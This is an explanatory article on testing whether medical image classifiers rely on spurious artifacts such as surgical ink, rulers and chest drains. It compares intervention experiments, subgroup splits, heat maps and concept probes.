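In their 2026 benchmark, Müller and Berens added a subtle image filter to retinal scans so that it usually matched the diagnosis. Without a repair, the AUC was 0.99 on scans without the filter, 0.92 when the filter was unrelated to disease, and 0.74 when the link was reversed. With the best repair, the AUC was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 in the same three tests. That repair was to show the network rare combinations of filter and diagnosis more often, and to penalize statistical dependence between the features used for the filter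 and those used for the diagnosis.

On the chest X-rays with a planted link to the patient's sex, repeating the rare combinations raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.46 to 0.84. A method using a reversed signal, as in Learning Not to Learn, reached only 0.64. Repetition would not have been possible in the ink experiment, which left no benign inked images to repeat.

These test sets contain different selections of cases, so they measure how well a model performs on a new mix of patients. They don't show whether the filter would change the result for one patient. Researchers at GSK and Imperial College London came closer to testing that when they changed the view of each chest X-ray before and after retraining their classifiers, though their test depends on the quality of the generated edits.

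Repairing a model can also remove useful features. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, planted artifacts in skin images, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings, and report that they reduced the resulting biases in several types of network. They warn that suppressing an artifact inside a network may also suppress valid features stored in a similar way. In a skin classifier, for example, the colors of a suspicious lesion may be mixed up with natural variation in skin tone. An ink test alone would not reveal this damage, so researchers should also test the repaired model on unmarked lesions on different skin tones.

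### When the repair and the test use the same artifact

A repaired model may pass a test because it has learned to ignore only one version of an artifact. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues reduced this risk by using six frames for training and five different ones for testing. But all of them were black shapes that software had pasted onto the image, so the results don't show whether the repaired networks would ignore the soft, uneven dark corners that a real dermatoscope produces.

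Boland and colleagues tested CutMix, a common training method that replaces part of one image with a patch from another. It reduced the sensitivity gap from 84 points to 12 when the artifact was a square in a random position, but the gap stayed at 100 points when the artifact was noise. Success with one form of artifact is therefore a poor reason to trust the same method with another. The results don't show whether a model repaired for squares would fail on noise, because each network faced the same kind of artifact in training and testing.

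The ink experiment by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei was more demanding in this respect, because their networks learned from ink in public images and were then tested on real ink that doctors in Heidelberg had drawn on 107 nevi. Differences between the two sets of markings may explain some of the remaining gap. Their ruler test used only digital rulers, and Heidelberg's scale-bar study found that the effect of such rulers can vary greatly with their design.

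Researchers could make the test stricter by keeping whole categories of artifact out of the repair. The masks from Wegley and colleagues would be useful because they cover thousands of real rulers and several colors of ink. A team could train with blue and purple ink, then test with red, green and black. It could also keep all the rulers from one manufacturer for the final test. The team would then compare the repaired and unrepaired models on the same pairs of images, counting class changes in each direction separately for familiar and unfamiliar artifacts.

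## Heat maps, concept probes and data-set counts compared with interventions

An experiment that changes an image tests only the artifact someone chose to change. Researchers can also look for signs of reliance in unaltered images. They can count how often an artifact accompanies each diagnosis, compare how well the model performs on images with and without it, identify which pixels affect the score, or examine what the network's internal layers contain.

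### Counting ink in an image archive

In a public archive of skin images, 52 of 2,169 melanomas (2.4%) and 214 of 9,303 nevi (2.3%) had ink markings, so ink is almost useless for telling the two apart. Ink multiplied the odds of melanoma by 32 in the imagined training set, but by only about 1.04 in this archive. Even a factor of about 1.4, the top of the 95% confidence interval, would raise a score of 0.10 to just under 0.14.

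Yet at least 41 of the Heidelberg nevi changed class when there was real ink on the skin. The two results don't conflict, because the commercial product was trained on more than 120,000 images, and nobody outside the company can count how many of them show ink. The archive count covers only 11,472 images. Even if the training set included the whole archive, more than nine-tenths of the training images would be uncounted, and inked melanomas could be common among them.

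The effect could also have arisen without any such imbalance. About one image in 43 has ink, so a network has few chances to learn that ink doesn't matter, and purple ink may look like the pigment of a melanoma. The archive count can't show which explanation is correct.

Even if melanomas and nevi are inked equally often across a data set, a network could still use ink to tell them apart. For example, one hospital might mostly ink melanomas and another mostly nevi. A network that recognizes each hospital's camera could then learn to associate ink with melanoma in the first hospital's pictures and with nevi in the second's.

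Counts can also point the wrong way, as they did for rulers in the 2022 insertion test by Mikołajczyk and colleagues.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Another approach is to split the test images by whether they contain the artifact and compare the model's performance on each group. The best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A model that relies on drains will therefore mostly detect pneumothorax in patients who are already being treated, and may miss untreated patients who are in danger.

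In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found this pattern by reviewing the mistakes of a public reproduction of CheXNet, a widely studied chest X-ray network. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, and then labeled the drains in the test set. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on a second data set.

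| AUC for collapsed lung | All cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the first study, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly described patients who needed the model least.

Software can help find such groups. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. The same procedure failed on bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%).

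The gap in AUC doesn't prove that the model uses drains. Doctors might insert drains mainly for large collapses, which are easier to see. A model that ignored drains would then still do better on patients with drains. The same confounding by indication affects comparisons of inked and uninked moles.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested whether the size of the lung collapse explains why models do better on patients with chest tubes. They used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down, 760 of them with a collapsed lung. Among patients with one collapsed lung, tubes were present in 75% of the collapses under 1 centimeter, 78% of those between 1 and 2, and 72% of those over 2, so size can't explain much of the difference in performance at this hospital. Models trained on public data still did better on patients with tubes when the collapses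 were of similar size.

The researchers also recorded tubes in the X-rays without a collapsed lung. This allowed a much harder test, in which the X-rays showing a collapsed lung had no tubes and the others did. One prototype lost all ability to tell the two groups apart. A later prototype, trained on images with every collapse outlined, depended less on the tubes. Its AUC was 0.831 for collapses without a tube and 0.892 for those with one, compared with 0.601 and 0.767 for the earlier prototype. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet did poorly on collapses of every size without tubes, and better as the share of collapses with tubes rose.

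This is good evidence, but patients with tubes may still differ in ways nobody recorded, such as other equipment on the chest. Splitting the results also works only for properties that have labels. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method misses failures caused by features of the image signal that are not in any clinical record.

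### Removing the collapse and keeping the drain

An intervention supports the conclusion about drains. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to erase the collapse from X-rays while leaving the drain in place. The diffusion model had also learned to associate the two, so an ordinary edit could remove both. To prevent this, the researchers used one mask to mark the area to change and another to restore the drain after every step.

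They obtained 628 usable images with a drain and no collapse, compared with only 16 in the original test set. They then tested a standard classifier and one that had also learned to outline collapses and drains.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, collapse removed and drain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Also trained to outline collapses and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

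The standard classifier still labeled about 82% of the edited images as showing a collapsed lung. Poor editing can't easily explain this, because the other classifier labeled most of the same images as showing no collapse.

The experiment reverses the usual before-and-after test by changing the disease and keeping the artifact. The standard classifier's output hardly changes when the collapse is removed from an image that contains a drain. But something else left in the image could have contributed to that output, so measuring reliance on the drain itself would require erasing the drain and keeping the collapse.

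Pérez-García and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different sources. It was right on 99.1% of ordinary test images but only 5.5% of positive images from which the editor had removed the signs of disease. The subgroup comparison and the intervention lead to the same conclusion about drains, but only the intervention could supply hundreds of examples of a combination that is rare in hospital images.

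### What a bright region means

The Heidelberg heat maps were gradient maps. The brightness at pixel i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, or how steeply the score f changes with the pixel's value xᵢ.

The slope can be very different from the effect of removing the artifact. Suppose a classifier calculates z = −3 + 8a for a certain mole, where a is the darkness of the ink from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and converts z to a score with the logistic function. The score is 0.05 without ink and 0.99 with full ink. At full darkness the score is already close to its maximum of 1, so the slope there is only 0.05. The ink would look faint on the heat map even though it determines the diagnosis.

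A heat map can also highlight two neighboring pixels when brightening both would leave the score unchanged, because brightening one raises the score and brightening the other lowers it by the same amount.

A bright line of ink on the map therefore shows that small changes to those pixels would affect that image's score. Removing the ink might still not change the diagnosis, and a map of absolute slopes doesn't show whether the ink raises or lowers the score. An artifact in a dark region may still affect the diagnosis. In Heidelberg, the maps agreed with the experiment because the ink stood out on nevi whose scores had risen, but the second photograph was needed to identify those nevi.

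Many studies use Grad-CAM, which weights the patterns in a late layer of the network by their influence on the output and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Its maps are smoother but coarser than pixel-based maps, so a bright patch may cover both the ink and the edge of the mole.

### Measuring attention to ink across a data set

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, tested whether heat maps can reveal how a network learned to treat ink. They had 12,563 ordinary clinical photographs of skin lesions, about two-thirds of them with ink marking a biopsy site. They trained the same kind of network on three selections of these images:

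- In the original set, the share with ink varied between diagnoses, from 48% of nevi to 76% of actinic keratoses, which are rough patches caused by sun damage.
- In the balanced set, 66% of the images of every diagnosis had ink.
- In the ink-only set, every image had ink.

A separate network located the ink, and the researchers averaged the heat-map values over the inked pixels for each diagnosis. If a network has learned to associate ink with particular diagnoses, these averages should differ between diagnoses. As expected, they varied more for the original network than for the balanced one (variance 0.007 compared with 0.003), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .33).

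Ink drew the most attention in melanomas, and possibly also in nevi and seborrheic keratoses (harmless, often dark growths). The frequency of ink in each diagnosis does not easily explain this, because only 58% of the melanomas had ink, less than the average for the whole collection. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may resemble the pigment in these lesions, but say that this needs further experiments. If they are right, a network could treat ink as a sign of melanoma even when ink is no more common in melanomas than in other lesions in its training data.

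The maps were also somewhat useful for predicting errors. In groups of images with more heat on the ink, accuracy was higher for melanomas and seborrheic keratoses but lower for the other diagnoses. This pattern is consistent with a network that uses ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. But some ways of calculating and averaging the heat didn't predict errors at all, so the finding depends partly on the choice of map.

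The group's intervention separated the networks more clearly than the heat maps did, since the difference between the heat maps could have been chance. They replaced everything except the ink with the image's average color, which removed the lesion. The original network kept its diagnosis for 52% of the images. The balanced network switched to the category "Other" for 79% of them, which is a sensible answer when there is no lesion. The networks clearly responded differently to the missing lesion, but an unchanged diagnosis doesn't prove that the ink produced it, and the heavily edited images are unlike anything in a clinic.

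### Comparing the heat maps of three networks

OSCAR, a newer method, compares heat maps between networks to test for a suspected shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) applied it to chest X-rays in which the patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs. The method requires the network under test, a second trained on balanced data, and a third that predicts the patient's sex.

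The software divides every heat map into regions and ranks them from most to least important. For each network, it takes the median rank of each region over all the test images. It then calculates how closely the tested network's ranking matches the sex-predicting network's, after subtracting the part of each that the balanced network's ranking can explain. This partial correlation is high if the tested network's heat maps emphasize the regions used to predict sex more than the diagnosis itself requires.

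When only 50 of the 10,000 training X-rays broke the link between sex and diagnosis, the partial correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and the regions. As the researchers added more exceptions, it fell toward zero, and accuracy rose in the patient group where it was lowest. This measure clearly followed the strength of the planted link, unlike the heat-map variance in the ink study.

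The researchers also intervened inside the network, turning down its response in the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and turning it up in regions linked to the task. On photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair color, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% in one network. The same adjustments in the wrong places left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, however, accuracy for the worst-served group rose only from 26% to 30% in one network and fell slightly in another. Achara and colleagues think the signs of sex are spread across the chest, which would make them hard to suppress region by region.

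OSCAR would suit some artifacts better than others because it assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image, as in chest X-rays. Dark corners are always at the edge of a photograph, but a line of ink can be anywhere around a mole, so its effect could disappear in the median ranking. Any faults in the heat maps would also affect OSCAR's results, and a correlation between two rankings doesn't prove that the networks use the same features.

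### Reading an artifact from the network's layers

A concept probe tests whether a network's internal features can be used to predict that an image contains an artifact. Researchers run labeled images through the network and record the numbers that one layer produces. They train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether an image has, for example, a ruler. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer contains information about rulers.

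A concept probe can detect information that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has one feature for an irregular border and another for ink, and the output is z = 3 × border + 0 × ink. A probe can detect the ink perfectly, although ink has no effect on the diagnosis.

In the OSCAR experiments, for example, a probe could read the patient's sex from an X-ray network trained on data with the strong planted link, with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was still 0.909 for the same kind of network trained on balanced data, even though the shortcut had largely gone. In another type of network, the AUC fell further, from 0.877 to 0.758, but the probe could still read sex fairly well. Deleting the information the probe had used did not affect the biased networks' performance.

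A probe can appear to detect an artifact even when the layer does not encode it. Suppose a test set has 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, with ink on 90 of the melanomas and none of the nevi. A probe that uses only the diagnosis, answering "ink" for every melanoma and "no ink" for every nevus, is right on 190 of the 200 images. This 95% accuracy results from the choice of test images and doesn't show whether the network detects ink.

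### Dividing up the variation

Rane and colleagues designed ICON to avoid this second error. It doesn't test one artifact at a time. It considers all the labeled artifacts together with the diagnosis, and divides the variation in a layer's features among them. The shares always add up to 1:

share of each artifact + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share = 1

The calculation first finds the combination of labels and the combination of features that vary together most strongly, subtracts them, and repeats until another pair would add very little. It then divides the variation explained by each pair among the original labels, starting with the label that has the largest weight in the combination. That label receives credit for all the variation it can explain, and each later label receives credit only for the additional variation it explains.

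In a simplified example with a single pair, the diagnosis alone explains 40% of the variation, ink alone explains 35%, and the two together explain 41%. Ink would seem almost as important as the diagnosis if each were measured separately. ICON attributes 40% to the diagnosis and 1% to ink, and leaves the other 59% unexplained.

The researchers trained a skin classifier on images without the dark microscope circles they had used as a planted shortcut. They then added the circles to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images used for the audit. As that proportion grew, the correlation between circles and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, while the classifier stayed the same. The probe's score for the circles also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all artifacts and diagnoses. The circles' share of ICON's total stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

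ICON did respond when the shortcut was real. As classifiers were trained with circles on more of the melanomas, the circles' share of the output that the labels explained rose from about zero to 43%, which agrees with the removal test on the same classifiers. Every classifier's early layers contained information about the circles, but in the clean classifier this information faded before the output.

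Rane and colleagues make the questionable assumption that the circles have zero true importance in the clean classifier because its training images contained none. The classifier can't have learned the circles as a shortcut, but it could still respond to them because they are unfamiliar, like the response to dark corners that Pewton and colleagues found. Comparing the clean classifier's scores before and after adding a circle to each test image would show whether the true effect is zero.

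ICON could also miss a real effect when ink and melanoma almost always occur together in the audit images. It assigns their shared variation to whichever of the two has the larger weight. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, ICON attributes little of the variation to ink, even if the network uses it. The researchers describe this rule as a convention for reducing false positives.

They also say ICON has three limits. It detects only information stored in a roughly linear way. Its unexplained share mixes missing labels with information stored in more complicated forms. It also can't name an artifact that nobody labeled. The unexplained share was about 80% or more in the hidden layers of the skin classifiers, so those layers could hold a lot of information that the labels didn't cover.

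In one of their experiments, a network guessed from brain MRI scans whether a person was a binge drinker, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, whereas a probe also pointed to several health measures. To test the role of sex, the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% of random guessing. For another network, which estimated age, the probe ranked employment status as the most important property after age itself. ICON gave employment status a share of almost zero, and a statistical test that accounted for age and the other properties found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimates.

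### Choosing what to test

Methods that leave the image unchanged are most useful for deciding which interventions to run. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests because the method is only observational. In 2020, Mikołajczyk and colleagues clustered heat maps to find suspicious patterns, then inserted black frames to measure their effect. Similarly, the radiologist's review of missed collapsed lungs identified chest drains as a possible problem, which later studies could then examine with matched groups and edited X-rays.

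The methods can also suggest different kinds of test. If an artifact appears more often with one diagnosis than another, that is a reason to insert it into images of the diagnosis where it is less common. If a heat map is bright along a ruler, researchers can vary the ruler's position and design. A large unexplained share in ICON is a reason to label more properties before deciding what to edit.

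A developer should test ink, rulers and dark corners in any new skin classifier, whatever the results of data-set counts and heat maps. Someone who chose which artifacts to test by their frequency in the public archive would have left out ink, because it was about equally common on melanomas and nevi. Developers should use counts and heat maps to add less obvious artifacts to the tests.

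## What a changed or an unchanged score does not establish

If a mole's malignancy score rises after a doctor draws on the skin beside it in ink, concluding that the classifier learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma requires the first three premises in the table. Applying that conclusion to another clinic also requires the fourth.

| Premise | Objection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ink changed | Pressure, focus, glare or framing may differ too | A second photograph without ink, a random order, and a photograph after washing |
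| The network learned the response | An unfamiliar mark can also move a score | Marks in other colors, and a comparison model that never saw the artifact |
| Ink is irrelevant to the diagnosis | Doctors ink moles they suspect, so ink may predict melanoma | None; the answer depends on what the classifier is for |
| The result applies elsewhere | Skin, pens, cameras and software differ | Repeating the test |

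### Was the ink the only change?

The test uses what the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. Two photographs of a mole always differ in more than one circumstance, so they don't meet the method's condition.

A doctor who presses the lens harder for the second photo squeezes blood out of the small vessels and makes the lesion paler. Drawing may redden the skin, and wet ink may cause glare. If the camera sets exposure and color automatically, a dark violet line could also change the brightness and tint of the whole picture, including the mole. The score might then rise because the mole looks different, even if the network ignores the line. Small changes to an image can alter a network's classification. When Young and colleagues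 rotated or flipped images or adjusted their brightness and contrast, 6.5% to 22% of lesions had false positives or false negatives as a result, depending on the test set.

Careful photography removes some of the differences. Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, describe a smartphone app that helps clinicians center the lesion, has them photograph it from about 5 centimeters away, and prompts them to retake the picture if it is blurred or badly exposed. An ink study could apply the same rules to both photographs and lock the camera's exposure and color settings.

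Checking for other differences requires extra photographs. Two of these correspond to checks that *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* uses on edited X-rays. A second photograph without ink is equivalent to an edit that changes nothing, and a photograph taken after the ink is washed off is equivalent to reversing an edit.

Suppose a mole scores 0.10 and 0.12 in two unmarked photographs, 0.60 with ink, and 0.14 after washing. That pattern would be hard to explain without the ink. If the last score were 0.55, either the drawing would have changed the skin or the washing would have left a stain. Gentian violet is difficult to remove, so a washable pen of the same color would give a clearer result.

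Researchers can also vary the order of the marked and unmarked photographs. They would photograph a random half of the moles with ink first, then wash off the ink and photograph them again. Suppose ink adds 0.30 to the score, and the second photograph of any mole scores 0.05 higher because handling has reddened the skin. The marked photograph would score 0.35 higher than the unmarked one if it came second, but 0.25 higher if it came first. The average of the two, 0.30, is the effect of the ink.

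Another check is to crop both photographs to the same rectangle around the mole, leaving out the ink. If the two crops get different scores, the mole or the camera settings changed. The Heidelberg researchers cropped only the marked photographs, so their results don't include this comparison.

Digital ink raised the scores of 20 nevi about as much as real ink did. Adding a line in Photoshop doesn't change the pressure, focus or exposure, so those can't explain the digital ink's effect, and they probably contributed little to the real ink's effect.

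### Did the network learn the response?

Even if the ink alone raised the score, the network may not have learned to associate ink with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues trained a network on images without dark corners, and it still classified almost every lesion with large dark corners as melanoma.

A network can respond strongly without having learned anything about the disease, as shown by the 18 classifiers that Rahman and colleagues trained on shuffled diagnoses. Before the first test, the researchers had set a limit on how far generated changes to the lesion could move such a classifier's output. The limit was a factor of about 2.7 in the predicted odds of melanoma, in either direction. Seven of the 18 would have exceeded it.

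A comparison model is the most direct control. *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a study using small everyday photographs, includes one. It reports that adding a patch to 9,000 test images changed 33.5% of the predictions of a model that had learned the patch as a shortcut, but only 1.2% of those of a matching model trained without it. Nearly all of the first model's response therefore came from the shortcut it had learned. Further training on counterexamples reduced the 33.5% to about 10%.

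Hospitals can't do this with a commercial product because they have no copy of it trained on ink-free images, but they can draw other marks instead. The table shows what three explanations would predict if the lines had the same width, position and contrast with the skin.

| Explanation | Violet line | Yellow line | Brown line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network learned that surgical ink goes with melanoma | Score rises | Little change | Little change |
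| The network reacts to any unfamiliar mark | Score changes | Score changes by a similar amount | Score changes by a similar amount |
| The network mistakes dark marks for pigment | Score may rise | Little change | Score rises most |

Real results may not match a single row. A network that learned to associate ink with melanoma might have learned the general shape of a pen line, and then yellow would affect it as much as violet. Similar responses to every color would therefore not rule out a learned association, but a much larger response to violet than to the other two would be good evidence for one. The red circle that Mikołajczyk and colleagues added to skin images served the same purpose.

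The direction of the change can help distinguish a learned association with ink from a reaction to an unfamiliar object. If ink was more common on melanomas in training, a learned association should raise the score, whereas an unfamiliar object might lower it just as often as raise it. The scores of the Heidelberg nevi rose, which fits a learned association. But they would also rise if the network responded to ink as if it were pigment, so the direction can't separate those two explanations.

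### Could ink be legitimate evidence?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the Heidelberg classifier as an example of a model that relies on traces of a doctor's judgment. A doctor might ink a mole because the patient says it has been bleeding, which the photograph doesn't show. The ink would then carry real information about the diagnosis, and the most accurate classifier for such images would have to use it.

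D'Amour and colleagues describe the ink as surrounding lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The Heidelberg group itself made only the weaker suggestion that markings may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. The objection is serious even if this is only a possibility, because ink could then be a valid cue for a classifier, at least on images like those it learned from.

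But a clinic uses the classifier to help make the judgment that the ink records. Suppose 1% of the moles a doctor sees are melanomas, and her suspicion multiplies the odds by 10. A mole she suspects then has about a 9% chance of being melanoma. She inks it and runs the classifier, which gets no useful information from the lesion but multiplies the odds by 10 because of the ink. If she treats this as independent evidence, she will count her own suspicion twice, multiplying the odds by 10 again and arriving at about 50%.

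A classifier that uses surgical ink could miss melanomas, which may be worse than flagging harmless moles. If a doctor mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole, she won't ink it, and the missing ink lowers the melanoma's score. The classifier would therefore tend to repeat her mistake when a second opinion is most valuable. It would also often agree with doctors, which might make it look more accurate than it is.

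A formal definition helps to separate the facts about the classifier from the judgment about its use. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model f counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property never changes the output:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

For ink, X(z) is the photograph of a mole with marking z, and X(z′) is what that photograph would have been with a different marking or none. An experiment can show that a classifier fails this condition, but not that the classifier should meet it. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgment to the analyst. They give the example of a model that uses a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it, which may be reasonable for some purposes and not for others.

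A classifier that uses surgical ink might be useful for searching an old archive for probable melanomas when no doctor is involved, but a product sold as a second opinion should ignore the ink. A developer who wants to include the doctor's suspicion could add it as a separate input, like the patient's age, so that users know the score already takes it into account.

### Would another clinic get the same result?

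The Heidelberg experiment tested one product, as it was in 2018, with one kind of ink and mostly fair-skinned patients. A black or green pen might have a different effect even on the same patient.

Classifiers often perform differently on new patients. Bezerra and colleagues trained networks on a public image collection to distinguish six skin conditions. The networks' accuracy averaged 74.6% on test images from that collection, 49.8% on images from a Brazilian hospital, and 16.7% on a third collection known for its range of skin tones. The mix of conditions also differed between the collections, so skin tone and cameras may explain only part of the drop.

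The same score can also mean different things in different places. On one set of ordinary clinical images, a classifier built by Young and colleagues was right 77.2% of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90.7%. Even if ink changed the odds by the same factor in two clinics, it could push many more moles over the threshold in one than in the other.

Software updates are a less obvious problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test images (P = .007). Ten skin classifiers trained the same way varied in accuracy on one of the darker skin types by more than chance would easily explain (P = .03), though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

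Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei planted an ink shortcut and found large differences in accuracy between six runs of the same training procedure. The result of a before-and-after test therefore applies only to the set of weights tested. Retraining a product, even on the same images, could make it respond more or less strongly to ink without visibly changing its ordinary test results.

Testing an update takes little work because the company can run each new version on the original pairs of photographs, without recruiting more patients, as long as it never uses those photographs for training. Testing a new camera requires new photographs, testing a new pen requires new markings, and testing a different range of skin types requires different patients.

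Official guidance is more general. Müller and Berens note that the EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization's guidelines and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices all emphasize robustness. According to D'Amour and colleagues, some reporting standards for medical AI also require tests on data that differ from the training data. A developer could meet such a requirement by testing at a second hospital where nobody inks moles before photographing them. A general robustness requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will test whether the model relies on ink, or repeat that test after an update.

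Dermatology also has a checklist for reports on image-based AI, published by Daneshjou and colleagues. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* mentions it as one basis for standard methods and argues that guidelines should cover the whole workflow. For ink, this would mean reporting whether staff mark the skin before or after photographing it. A useful report would also list the artifacts tested, the software version and the threshold.

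### What an unchanged score can hide

If a new version of the classifier gives marked and unmarked moles almost the same scores, it may still classify a few moles differently when they are marked. A study of 107 moles can easily miss a low rate of such changes, but a larger study would not solve every problem.

A score may stay the same because the ink did not reach the network. A line 3 pixels wide in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 1 pixel when software reduces the photograph to a width of 300. Cropping can also remove ink. The app that Bezerra and colleagues describe stores the whole photograph but also makes a square crop of its center for networks that need square inputs, and this crop could cut off a line near the edge. Cropping would protect patients only from marks far from the mole. Researchers should look at the processed image as well as the photograph.

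Scores near 1 can't rise much. The Heidelberg melanomas averaged 0.94 without ink and 1.00 with it, while the nevi's average rose by 0.38. This difference doesn't show that the classifier responded less to ink on melanomas, because a fiftyfold increase in the odds would raise a nevus's score from 0.05 to 0.72 but a melanoma's only from 0.94 to 0.999.

Nevi have the opposite problem. Many start with scores near 0, so they can hardly reveal an artifact that lowers scores, as rulers mostly did in the 2022 insertion test. To detect that kind of artifact, researchers need melanomas or borderline lesions. If they have access to the network, they can also compare z, the last layer's output before the software converts it to a score, because z isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1.

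A small change in score can also mislead when a classifier's scores barely vary. If they all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, a change of 0.02 can matter a great deal. One of Rahman and colleagues' shuffled-diagnosis classifiers gave nearly the same output for every image. Its largest response was only 2.3% of the typical figure for the melanoma classifiers in raw units, but 47% when responses were measured relative to each classifier's normal range.

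Opposite changes can also cancel out. The following invented test has 100 nevi, half of them photographed with a ruler, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Nevi | Score without ink | Score with ink | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a ruler | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| 50 without a ruler | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Every nevus changes class, yet specificity is 50% both with and without ink. McNemar's test shows no difference because 50 nevi change in each direction. The histogram of scores is also the same before and after, with 50 nevi at 0.20 and 50 at 0.70. The effect appears only when each nevus's two scores are compared, which gives a mean absolute change of 0.50.

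This is why Veitch and colleagues define invariance for each case. Equal distributions of scores are a weaker condition, and the invented classifier meets it despite failing invariance for every mole. In practice, changes in scores are unlikely to cancel out this completely. In one of their experiments on product reviews, Veitch and colleagues trained models to meet a version of the weaker condition, and changing a planted marker in the text then switched as few as 1.4% of the predictions.

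The example also shows how one artifact's effect can depend on another. Splitting the results by whether a ruler is present would reveal the pattern, but the images with rulers might simply come from a different camera or clinic. To test whether the ruler itself is responsible, researchers could photograph each mole four times: with neither artifact, with only the ruler, with only the ink, and with both. The number of versions doubles with every artifact added, so all combinations of the seven kinds in DermArtifactDB would require 128 images per lesion. Software could produce that many, but photographing them all on a patient would be impractical.

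Sometimes a single change to an image has opposing effects on the score. When Rahman and colleagues used their generative model to add blood vessels to a lesion, the model also weakened the pigment network, another feature on the melanoma checklist. Their exploratory analysis suggests that such side effects hid part of the classifiers' response to the vessels. Similarly, a thick pen line across the edge of a mole could add a color that raises the score while covering a ragged border that had also raised it.

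An artifact may also affect only a few lesions. In the 2020 insertion test, rulers changed the scores by 1 or 2 points on average, but a few lesions switched from malignant to benign. If ink affected one nevus in a hundred, about a third of studies with 107 nevi would include no affected nevus. Researchers should examine the largest individual changes and photograph those nevi again to see whether the changes recur.

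Whatever its result, a test for ink does not show whether a classifier relies on artifacts that nobody thought to test. A classifier could ignore ink and still rely on a date printed in the corner of the image or on the color balance of one hospital's camera. A large unexplained share in the method of Rane and colleagues would only hint that the classifier relies on an untested artifact.

Researchers can at least check that their test detects reliance on ink. As a positive control, they could use a network deliberately trained to rely on ink, like those of Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei. If its scores also stayed the same on the new photographs, there would be a problem with the photographs or the analysis, and the commercial product's unchanged scores would be very weak evidence that it ignores ink.
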